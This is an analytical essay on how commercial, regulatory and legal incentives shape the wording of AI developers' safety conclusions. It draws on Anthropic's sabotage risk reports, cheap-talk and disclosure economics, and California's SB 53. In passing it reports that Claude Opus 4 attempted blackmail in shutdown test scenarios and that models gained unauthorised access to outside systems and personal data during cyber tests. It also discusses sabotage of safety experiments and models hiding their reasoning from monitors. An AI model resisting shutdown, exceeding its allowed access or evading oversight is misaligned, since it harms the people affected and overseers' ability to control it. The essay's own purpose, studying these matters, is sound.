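# How incentives shape the language of AI developers' conclusions about their own models' safety

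## What is a developer's safety conclusion, and who writes it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models also publish their own judgements of how dangerous those models are. A company usually sums up its judgement in one sentence or rating, such as "low" or "very low", which is the developer's safety conclusion. Governments and customers read it, and the company stands to gain or lose money and reputation depending on how it is worded.

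One example comes from the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models. In the report, finished that October, the company concluded that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 would help bring about a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. A model is misaligned when it pursues or favours things that its developer did not intend and would object to.

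### The parts of the sentence

The risk described as very low is that of sabotage, which Anthropic defines as actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The definition excludes harm that people cause by deliberately misusing the model, and everyday faults such as flattering users. It sets no time limit on "later" and covers quite indirect harm. For example, it would count as sabotage if a model quietly spoiled a safety experiment so that a more dangerous successor got past safety checks.

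Anthropic's wording also changes between sections. In the introduction, it writes of the model's contribution to catastrophic risk, which is the difference in risk between a world with the model and a world without it. In the closing section, it writes of the risk of catastrophic outcomes that the model's actions substantially enable, which is a probability. This difference probably didn't affect anyone's thinking, but Anthropic hadn't defined the event as precisely as a bet or an insurance policy would require.

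"Very low" is the likelihood word, and "but not negligible" is a hedge, a word or clause that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. The hedge's wording also varies. Anthropic wrote "not completely negligible" in the report's summary, while the blog post that announced the report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), uses "not fully negligible". Both sound slightly closer to zero than "not negligible", but without numbers, readers can't tell whether the authors intended a difference.

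The conclusion covers Opus 4 and its close relative Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic had released both before it finished the report. The company explained that Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and that both newer models more often noticed when someone was testing them. Most of the evidence stops at August 20, 2025.

Anthropic gave no probability, saying it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". That is a fair reason for not publishing an exact figure, but a weaker one for not publishing a range or the separate estimates of people who could not agree.

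### Where such conclusions appear

A safety conclusion differs in kind from a test result. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) separate descriptive claims, such as a model's benchmark score, from normative ones, such as the claim that a model is "safe enough". Another laboratory can often rerun a benchmark, but Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of the broadest verdicts about a model's risk as near zero, because outsiders can find no method to follow.

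Three kinds of document matter here.

| Document | When it comes out | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | In advance, with later revisions | Which findings call for more safeguards or analysis |
| System card | With a new model | Whether to release that model |
| Risk report | Every three to six months, at Anthropic | Whether to go on developing and deploying the company's models |

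Twelve leading companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer's own policy requires further steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework of this kind. It requires each risk report to cover every model the company has publicly deployed by a given date, plus some it uses only internally. The company must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

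Anthropic started writing risk reports partly because its thresholds were getting hard to apply. Its older policy required a full argument about misalignment only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and the company published a sabotage report on the model anyway. Two weeks later, it began requiring regular risk reports.

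No release or safeguard depended on the conclusion of the 2025 pilot, because Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold and the conclusion appeared five months after the model did. The pilot is therefore a weak test of how pressure affects wording, since a company has less reason to slant a conclusion when no decision depends on it.

A developer's conclusions in different documents can seem to conflict because they are about different things. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing the next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.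 The system card was about one model and the filing was about the company's direction, so both statements can be true. But someone who read only the system card would come away with a very different impression from someone who read only the filing.

### Who drafts and who approves

Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky signed the pilot report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review on behalf of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an external one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

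In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2025) said the work took about six months. Much of it consisted of asking hundreds of colleagues concrete questions, such as who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The authors completed their main draft on August 20 and revised it until late October in response to the reviewers. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews and that they preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus.

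Even the title was a decision about wording. In other fields, Bowman explained, "safety case" tends to mean an argument built on rigorous methods and decades of frequency statistics, and AI safety is not there yet. The team settled on "risk report", which commits the authors to describing the level of risk and not to showing that it falls below some set limit. (Bowman kept "safety case" in the title of the talk.)

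Anthropic has since written down the procedure for its regular reports. Under the policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft the text, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on "any downstream deployment or development plans". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

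Outside review is compulsory only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusion. So the people who approve the wording are usually the people who decide whether to release the model, and often no outsider has to agree. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

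### Four ways the words can miss the evidence

A conclusion can be too reassuring, putting the risk lower or the certainty higher than the evidence allows. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes roughly this complaint about a later Anthropic report, the February 2026 edition. The reviewers did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

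A conclusion can also be so hedged that no evidence could contradict it. For example, "The system may pose some risk under certain conditions" is true of any machine. Such hedging is strategic vagueness when the writer keeps the wording imprecise to avoid the consequences of being precise.

Developers can also overstate the danger of their models, though this error is less familiar. In extreme test scenarios in which people were about to shut Opus 4 down, it sometimes tried to blackmail them. Anthropic found this behaviour rare and difficult to bring out, though more common than in earlier models, and saw no sign that it reflected a tendency in ordinary use. A developer that announced "our model blackmails its users" would be going well beyond that evidence, but might attract a lot of attention.

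Finally, a developer can stay silent, either by publishing no conclusion or by defining its scope so that an awkward model falls outside it. Anthropic disclosed that it had excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and gave its reasons, but a gap that nobody announces is much harder to find.

A sentence can be both too reassuring and too hedged, because reassurance depends on how readers interpret the words, while vagueness depends on how many different situations the words would fit. Suppose a developer's staff privately put some risk at 1 in 100, and the company describes it publicly as "very low but not negligible". A customer takes that to mean 1 in a million and relaxes. If the private figure later leaks, the company can reply that 1 in 100 is very low and that it did warn people the risk was not negligible. The phrase fits both figures, though they differ by a factor of ten thousand. These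 figures are invented, and Anthropic published none to compare them with.

### How likely, and how sure

A hedge can apply to likelihood or to analytic confidence, and people often confuse the two. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and analytic confidence is how good the writer thinks the evidence behind that estimate is. Suppose someone has tossed one coin ten thousand times and got heads about half the time, while a second coin belongs to a stranger and is untested. The best estimate for heads on the next toss is one half for both, but ten heads in a row should noticeably change the estimate for the stranger's coin and hardly change it for the tested one.

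In the pilot report, Anthropic described a likelihood as "very low but not negligible" and also stated how confident it was in its conclusions. It said it was "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment, but only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

The estimated likelihood of harm and the confidence in that estimate can change independently, so a rating of "low" doesn't show how confident the evaluator is. One disagreement with the pilot report slightly lowered METR's confidence in its conclusion, but the reviewers still agreed that the risk was low. In August 2026, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but admitted that it was less sure of this than in earlier reports.

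Moderate confidence in each of several premises can support a conclusion of very low risk if the premises are independent and any one of them would prevent catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe requires a model with dangerous goals, the skill to act on them and a failure of monitoring. If each has an independent chance of 1 in 10, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's team had at first hoped to argue in roughly this way, from three largely independent pillars, but Bowman reported that it did not quite work with current models. The models were capable enough to do real damage if nobody was watching, the team could not rule out rare lapses in their behaviour, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it would need.

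The pillars also aren't independent. Fairly simple monitoring is enough only while the model is bad at hiding its reasoning, so a model that got better at hiding it would weaken two defences at once. The conclusion rests instead on separate judgments about nine routes to harm. Outsiders can follow that argument but can't verify the conclusion by calculation.

The difficulty remained in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), where the company called unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It judged that two of its four supporting arguments made such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap, which readers cannot determine from the ratings alone.

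### Two explanations of a hedge

The words "but not negligible" may reflect honest uncertainty. The pilot report found no coherent dangerous goals in Opus 4, but it could not exclude rare episodes of bad behaviour. It lacked high confidence that its sabotage tests had drawn out everything the model could do. It also described the company as poorly protected against a model that leaked the company's secrets. Given those doubts, "very low" alone would have been too strong.

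The rival explanation is that companies hedge to protect themselves. A hedge does a company almost no harm when published and could help it a great deal after an accident, when the company can show that it gave a warning. It also makes the reassuring half of the sentence sound more careful, and so easier to believe.

Either explanation predicts the sentence Anthropic printed. Both may also be true of the same clause, since a researcher can add the words out of doubt and the executive who approves the report can keep them because they are useful.

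## What does a developer gain from reassuring, vague or alarming words?

Readers of a developer's safety conclusion want different things from it. A phrase that calms a customer may put off a recruit who wants to work on safety, and a warning that impresses safety researchers may annoy a government. A company therefore has several motives to slant its wording, not all of them towards reassurance.

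### What each audience rewards

Customers mostly reward reassurance. A business that lets a model edit its code or read its files wants to hear that the model won't sabotage anything. Customers seem to reward detail much less. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two had a model card, which is like a system card but shorter, but only about three-quarters had any fields specifically on safety. Safety sections often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered safety, and who made the model predicted this coverage better.

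Downloading a free model differs from signing a contract with a supplier, and Chae and colleagues counted keywords without checking whether the cards were accurate. Still, a developer looking at these figures would see no sign that a sparse card drives users away.

Developers use their most alarming language with investors. A US company must file a registration statement, the S-1, that lists what could go wrong before it first sells shares to the public. In the S-1 it made public on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The risk section was about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary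 risks*).

Such warnings, like hedges, do a company little harm, because investors expect them and "could" does not commit the company to a probability. A month before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock warning in which a company offered "no guarantee" that its products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation. The real warnings did not stop the sale. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and later slipped towards $1 trillion.

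Readers disagreed about whether the S-1 was alarming. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company wanted to sound like a normal business and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". They were probably comparing it with different things. The S-1 is extreme beside other companies' filings, but its few sentences about what "could" happen look mild beside the 10% to 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given of AI destroying humanity.

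Staff give a developer a reason to be candid, at least at Anthropic, where Nolan found that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Employees who think a conclusion is dishonest can leave or speak out. The researcher Jacob Coxon did both in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who had co-written the internal review of the 2025 pilot report, backed Coxon's comments. Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but said the risk from current models was still low. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, said that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. But employees who own shares have a motive to prefer calmer language.

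Admitting that a model is too dangerous to release costs a developer sales while its rivals go on selling. Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If that argument is right, even an employee who cares only about preventing catastrophe may have a reason to avoid a conclusion that would stop a release.

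Regulators can punish alarming words too. Anthropic told investors in the S-1 that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The possibilities it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company said it still expected to keep speaking out about AI policy. Alarming words can help a developer that wants new rules, especially if those rules would also bind its competitors.

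A company can create the same problem for itself. Holden Karnofsky, one of the pilot report's signatories, helped devise scaling policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled that one aim was to create "forcing functions": if a policy forbids training a model with some dangerous ability until certain safeguards exist, the company should hurry to build them. But the company could escape the obligation by not finding the ability. GovAI lists this among the justifications for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

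Outside safety researchers trust a developer more when it is candid, but it is unclear how much trust wording alone can win. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic replied that it was trying to create a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI, a demand that no risk report could have met.

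A developer can satisfy most of these audiences at once by sounding worried about future AI and calm about current models. Hubinger's two statements follow this pattern. They don't contradict each other, and someone who simply believed both would say the same. But the combination does the company very little harm, because the warning is about systems that nobody can buy yet.

### Alarm as advertising

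An alarming statement can also advertise a model's power. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, accused its rival Anthropic of this in April 2026, after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos to selected organisations and warned about the model's hacking abilities. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him calling this "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to building a bomb, threatening to drop it and then announcing that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

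The charge that warnings serve as advertising is plausible for some warnings and weak for others. If criminals could use a model to break into almost any computer, the same model would be very valuable to anyone who needs to secure one, so the warning and the sales pitch are nearly the same claim. A warning that a model deceives its operators is a much worse advertisement, because few businesses want a model that might deceive them, even if the warning hints that the model is intelligent.

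Some disclosures fall between alarming and reassuring. Anthropic said in the S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. The company added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Whether or not anyone intended it, this addition makes the models seem too good at their tasks rather than untrustworthy.

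Altman had an obvious interest in belittling a competitor's product. OpenAI later slowed the release of its own Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A delayed or restricted release costs money, so the warning behind it is more believable than one about a model already on general sale. That cost doesn't prove the warning is sincere, since scarcity can raise the price that selected customers will pay.

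### Why a slanted writer ends up vague

Economists have explained why a writer with a known bias ends up being vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. The sender can choose any message without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. A developer's rating of "low" fits the description fairly well, because outsiders cannot repeat the judgment behind it.

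Suppose a developer knows how serious its model's risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before hearing from the developer, the reader considers every value on the scale equally likely, which would be implausible if the scale measured the probability of catastrophe. The developer chooses a word. The reader works out which levels of risk would have led the developer to choose it, takes their average as an estimate, and acts on that estimate. The reader wants the estimate to equal the truth, while the developer wants it to be lower than the truth by an amount *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the reader's estimate and the estimate they want.

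Precise language, such as exact figures, cannot work here because the developer would always gain from a small lie. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the true risk is 0.5. If the reader believed whatever number the developer gave, the developer would say 0.4. A reader who expected this would add 0.1 back, so the developer would say 0.3, and so on.

Coarse language can survive, because it leaves only large lies available. Give the developer two words, "low" for risks below some cutoff *c* and "high" for risks above it. The reader's estimate is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". A developer whose risk lies exactly at the cutoff must find the two words equally good, or it would move the cutoff. The estimate it wants, *c* − *b*, must therefore lie midway between the two estimates it can produce:

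*c* − *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 + 2*b*.

When *b* is 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.7. The reader takes "low" to mean 0.35, the midpoint of 0 to 0.7, and "high" to mean 0.85, the midpoint of 0.7 to 1. If the true risk is 0.8, the developer wants the reader to believe it is 0.7. "High" is off by 0.15 and "low" by 0.35, so the developer says "high" even though it wants the reader to be less worried. If the true risk is 0.6, the developer wants the reader to believe it is 0.5, so it says "low", which is closer.

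The same reasoning works for more words. Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, for a sender who wants the estimate to be too high. For a developer who wants it too low, the rule is reversed, so each word's range is 4*b* wider than that of the next more alarming word. If the most alarming word's range has width *w*, the ranges of *N* words add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, *N* words can have distinct meanings only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

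| Slant *b* | Most words that survive | Range of each word | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.7; 0.7 to 1 | 0.35; 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53; 0.53 to 0.87; 0.87 to 1 | 0.27; 0.70; 0.93 |

Even a slant of 0.01 allows only seven words. The most reassuring word is always the vaguest. At *b* = 0.1, "low" includes risks of 0.65, which few people would call low, while "high" covers only risks that are in fact high.

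In this model, the developer gains nothing from vagueness. The reader knows about the slant and corrects for it, so the reader's estimates are right on average (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.5). But vagueness makes those estimates less precise, so the developer and the reader would both be better off if the developer could bind itself in advance to report the exact figure. Developers therefore have a reason to want some outside constraint on their wording.

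A worse outcome, which economists call babbling, is also always possible. If readers treat every safety conclusion as public relations, developers have no reason to choose their words with care, and readers are then right to ignore them. The most informative outcome isn't guaranteed, but Crawford and Sobel considered it more natural to expect, and according to Wolitzky, later work gives that view some formal support.

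A developer with a much stronger slant, which wants every risk to look as small as possible whatever the truth, couldn't credibly say anything about a single risk, but it might still be able to rank two risks credibly. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by truthfully saying which is better. For the same reason, a company's statement that sabotage worries it more than leaks could be more believable than its statement that both risks are low, provided admitting to either would hurt it about equally.

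### When silence should look like bad news

Test results differ from verdicts because a developer can publish them as evidence for others to check. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981, assuming that a firm can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and reached a much more hopeful conclusion.

Suppose a developer can either publish its true risk, again between 0 and 1, or say nothing, and wants the reader's estimate to be as low as possible. If readers at first assume that silent developers have an average risk of 0.5, every developer with a lower risk will publish. Those still silent then have risks between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, so those below 0.75 publish too. This continues until only a developer with a risk of 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, and readers are right to assume that a silent developer's risk is 1.

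Real companies often stay silent, and accounting theorists have offered two main reasons. The first, from Robert Verrecchia (1983), is that disclosure can itself harm a company. If publishing harms a developer as much as a rise of 0.1 in the reader's estimate would, developers with a risk above 0.8 stay silent, and readers estimate their average risk at 0.9. If the harm is equivalent to a rise of 0.25, half of all developers stay silent. AI developers do face such harms, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses may help attackers, show rivals how the company works, or lead to embarrassing headlines.

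Ronald Dye (1985) supposed that readers cannot tell whether a firm has the information. If there is a 1 in 4 chance that a developer never ran the test, every developer that ran it and found a risk above 2/3 can hide among those that didn't. Readers treat silence as a risk of 2/3, although the developers hiding a result have an average risk of 5/6. Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran before it wrote a system card, so Dye's explanation seems especially apt here.

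In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of gap in 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, written by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report's coverage of each topic from 0 (none) to 2 (full). The average was 1.30 for limitations and 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they had been chosen and paid. Only three of the 20 reports covered that last topic at all, though readers would need this information to estimate the writers' slant.

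If actual readers had behaved like Grossman and Milgrom's, the omission would have hurt the other 17, and there is no sign that it did. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, however, because four Google DeepMind documents in the sample had overall averages from 0.56 to 1.44. The company's commercial position is unlikely to have varied that much between documents, and habit or the preferences of different teams may have mattered more.

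### Where the models fit developers badly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the reader knows the size of the slant, but real readers mostly have to guess it, and some never consider it. If many customers take "low" at face value, the developer gains from slanted wording, and the result that it gains nothing on average no longer holds. Sophisticated readers may even be worse off because others are trusting, since a developer addressing trusting readers has a reason to use the reassuring word more often.

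The developer in their model also makes only one statement. When a developer publishes a series of risk reports, a misleading one could make readers doubt all the later ones. But a reputation for accuracy depends on readers eventually learning the truth, and they learn it very slowly when catastrophes are rare. A developer that poses a 1% risk of catastrophe a year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, while a developer that poses a 0.1% risk has about a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give readers little evidence of which developer was safer. Reputation works better for smaller claims that are soon tested, such as whether monitoring would catch a model breaking into a system.

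Such events seem to have mattered in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Axios reported that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change came less than three months before its S-1 became public, when a purely short-sighted company would have kept the calmer wording. This is limited evidence that reputation or honesty influenced the rating, because the incidents would have made "very low" hard to defend and "low" is still reassuring.

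Many writers also dislike saying false things. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik studies senders who can lie but find it unpleasant, a case between lying freely and being unable to lie. Kartik finds that these senders still exaggerate and readers still discount what they say, but more information gets through than if lying were free. In a safety conclusion, researchers would then choose a slightly calmer word than they would use in private, and experienced readers would take it to mean something slightly more worrying.

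Executives have the last word on Anthropic's risk reports, so even a scrupulous draft needs approval from people with different concerns. An author who cares about safety may also want readers to be less worried than the evidence warrants, if they believe a pause would let a more reckless rival take the lead.

Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, show that a sender who could not credibly tell either of two audiences anything in private can sometimes inform both in public. Suppose a developer wants customers to estimate its risk 0.35 too low. It also wants safety-minded recruits to estimate the risk 0.25 too high, so that its work looks important. If it spoke to either group privately, it could credibly use only one word, whatever the risk, so the word would convey nothing. If both groups read the same sentence and the developer cares about them equally, its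 slants mostly cancel, and the remaining 0.05 is small enough for it to use three different words credibly.

A developer that writes a separate document for each audience loses some of this benefit. The S-1, the system card and the risk report are all public, so anyone could compare them. But few customers will read 90 pages of risk factors, and few investors will read a system card.

The most important assumption may be that the developer already knows its risk. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) shows that a sender who must spend resources to learn something always passes on everything it learns. Roughly, the sender has no reason to spend resources on a fine distinction it intends to blur. The vagueness then comes from the testing rather than the wording. A developer that says "low" may be honestly reporting everything it knows, because it chose not to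 run a test that could tell a risk of 0.2 from one of 0.6.

This possibility makes vague wording harder to interpret. Anthropic explained its reduced confidence in the August report by saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios quotes it. That is an honest reason for a vaguer conclusion. But how much to spend on harder tests is a business decision, and the company has the same mixed motives in making it as in choosing its words.

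### The pressure on system cards

These models predict that developers will have a stronger incentive to understate risk in system cards as AI becomes more dangerous. If the true risk rises and governments become readier to stop a developer that admits it, the developer will want readers' estimates to fall further below the truth. This desired gap is *b* in Crawford and Sobel's model. As it grows, fewer words keep a distinct meaning, and the reassuring word covers a wider range of risk. A rating could stay at "low" for several successive AI models while the behaviour described in their system cards got steadily worse.

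Several practical changes would have the same effect. Faster development leaves less time to test each model and examine its card before the next model arrives. As companies guard their methods more closely, they will base more of their conclusions on evidence that outsiders cannot see, so readers will no longer be able to check some claims that they can check now. Developers may also let AI write much of a card before it is good enough at the task, and the text will then read well but contain reasoning mistakes that a tired reviewer would miss.

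Other changes could improve the cards. AI can repeat experiments and read far more records of a model's behaviour than people can. As the cards matter more, developers will have reason to spend more on them, and outsiders will have reason to check them more carefully. Nobody can tell from theory alone which effects will be larger, but the improvements would mostly help a developer learn more about its model, and the pressures would still affect how much of that it wants to disclose.

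Critics can also discourage disclosure, because a published card gives them something specific to attack. If they treat a developer with a poor card more harshly than one with no card, they raise what Verrecchia would call the cost of disclosure, and the developers with the most to hide will stop publishing first.

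## Does the law reward precision, hedging or silence?

US law applies different tests to a safety conclusion depending on who relies on it. California law covers what AI developers tell the public about catastrophic risk, securities law covers what they tell investors, and consumer law what they tell customers. A false sentence in a system card could cost a developer up to $1 million in California, but the same sentence in a share prospectus could cost it billions.

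### What California forbids and requires

California's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's most advanced models, or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban applies to every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Most of the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

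A developer can break the ban in an interview or a blog post, not only in a formal document. It also breaks the ban if it exaggerates the danger of its models, because that is a false statement too.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. The ban therefore doesn't cover a false claim that a model never flatters people. It is less clear whether the ban covers false claims about sabotage, because Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes quite indirect harm, and lawyers could argue about whether a spoiled safety experiment is part of "a single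 incident".

The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so the exemption doesn't cover a sincere but careless assurance, or a plausible one that its author didn't believe. It mostly protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong. It also gives developers a reason to run tests and keep records, since they may need to show why a conclusion was reasonable.

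SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. For smaller developers, this covers little more than the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

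Developers don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see it. This gap is important for misalignment because a model may have its best opportunities for sabotage when it works on its developer's own code and research.

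### The late amendments

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' objections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also made assessments of internal use confidential, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

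Anthropic supported the bill. Dario Amodei has since written, in a reply to a critic, that the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Even the original penalty was small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $10 million about every 80 minutes. The limit applies to each violation, so repeated false statements could cost more, but the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large developers. The law also forbids smaller developers to mislead the public but sets no fine for doing so.

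### Does the ban make silence safest?

A company can avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk by saying nothing about it. The ban on such statements could therefore discourage developers from discussing the risk at all, especially when their honest view differs from what officials or the public expect.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document faces the same maximum penalty as one that publishes a false statement. But the law requires only summaries in the transparency report, and the Assembly committee noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. Developers therefore seem more likely to write bland summaries than to say nothing. A developer might comply by writing that it assessed the model under its framework and found the risk acceptable, which would tell readers very little and be hard for the Attorney General to challenge.

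The objection is stronger for statements a developer is free not to make, such as those in interviews, blog posts or conference talks, because no duty to speak offsets the ban there. It is unclear whether the ban covers researchers who give their own estimates of the danger, as Evan Hubinger has, but a cautious legal department might still prefer that they keep quiet. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety incidents when they report serious concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but that protection doesn't mention journalists or the public.

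Without the ban, a duty to publish would be worth much less, because developers could meet it with false assurances. The disclosure models of Grossman and Milgrom, in which silence looks like bad news, assume that firms cannot lie in what they publish. SB 53 brings AI developers slightly closer to that condition. The rule on redactions also helps, because readers who know that a developer has removed something can ask why, but they can't ask about a test they don't know took place. Because the penalty is small and the exemption is broad, the ban probably adds only slightly to developers' existing reasons for saying little.

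Much depends on how California applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The paper lists how detailed safety frameworks must be among the choices the state still has to make. Watchdogs have already alleged breaches, but developers will have only a weak incentive to be precise until the state decides how much detail is enough.

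### When is an opinion false?

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time faces a much harsher rule. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required, or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

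According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the plan as of November 17, 2026, was to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. If a false statement came to light and the shares fell 10% below the middle of that range, buyers would lose about $6 billion, or 6,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company could reduce its liability by showing that something else had caused part of the fall. Still, the comparison helps explain why a developer might write more frightening sentences in a prospectus than in a system card.

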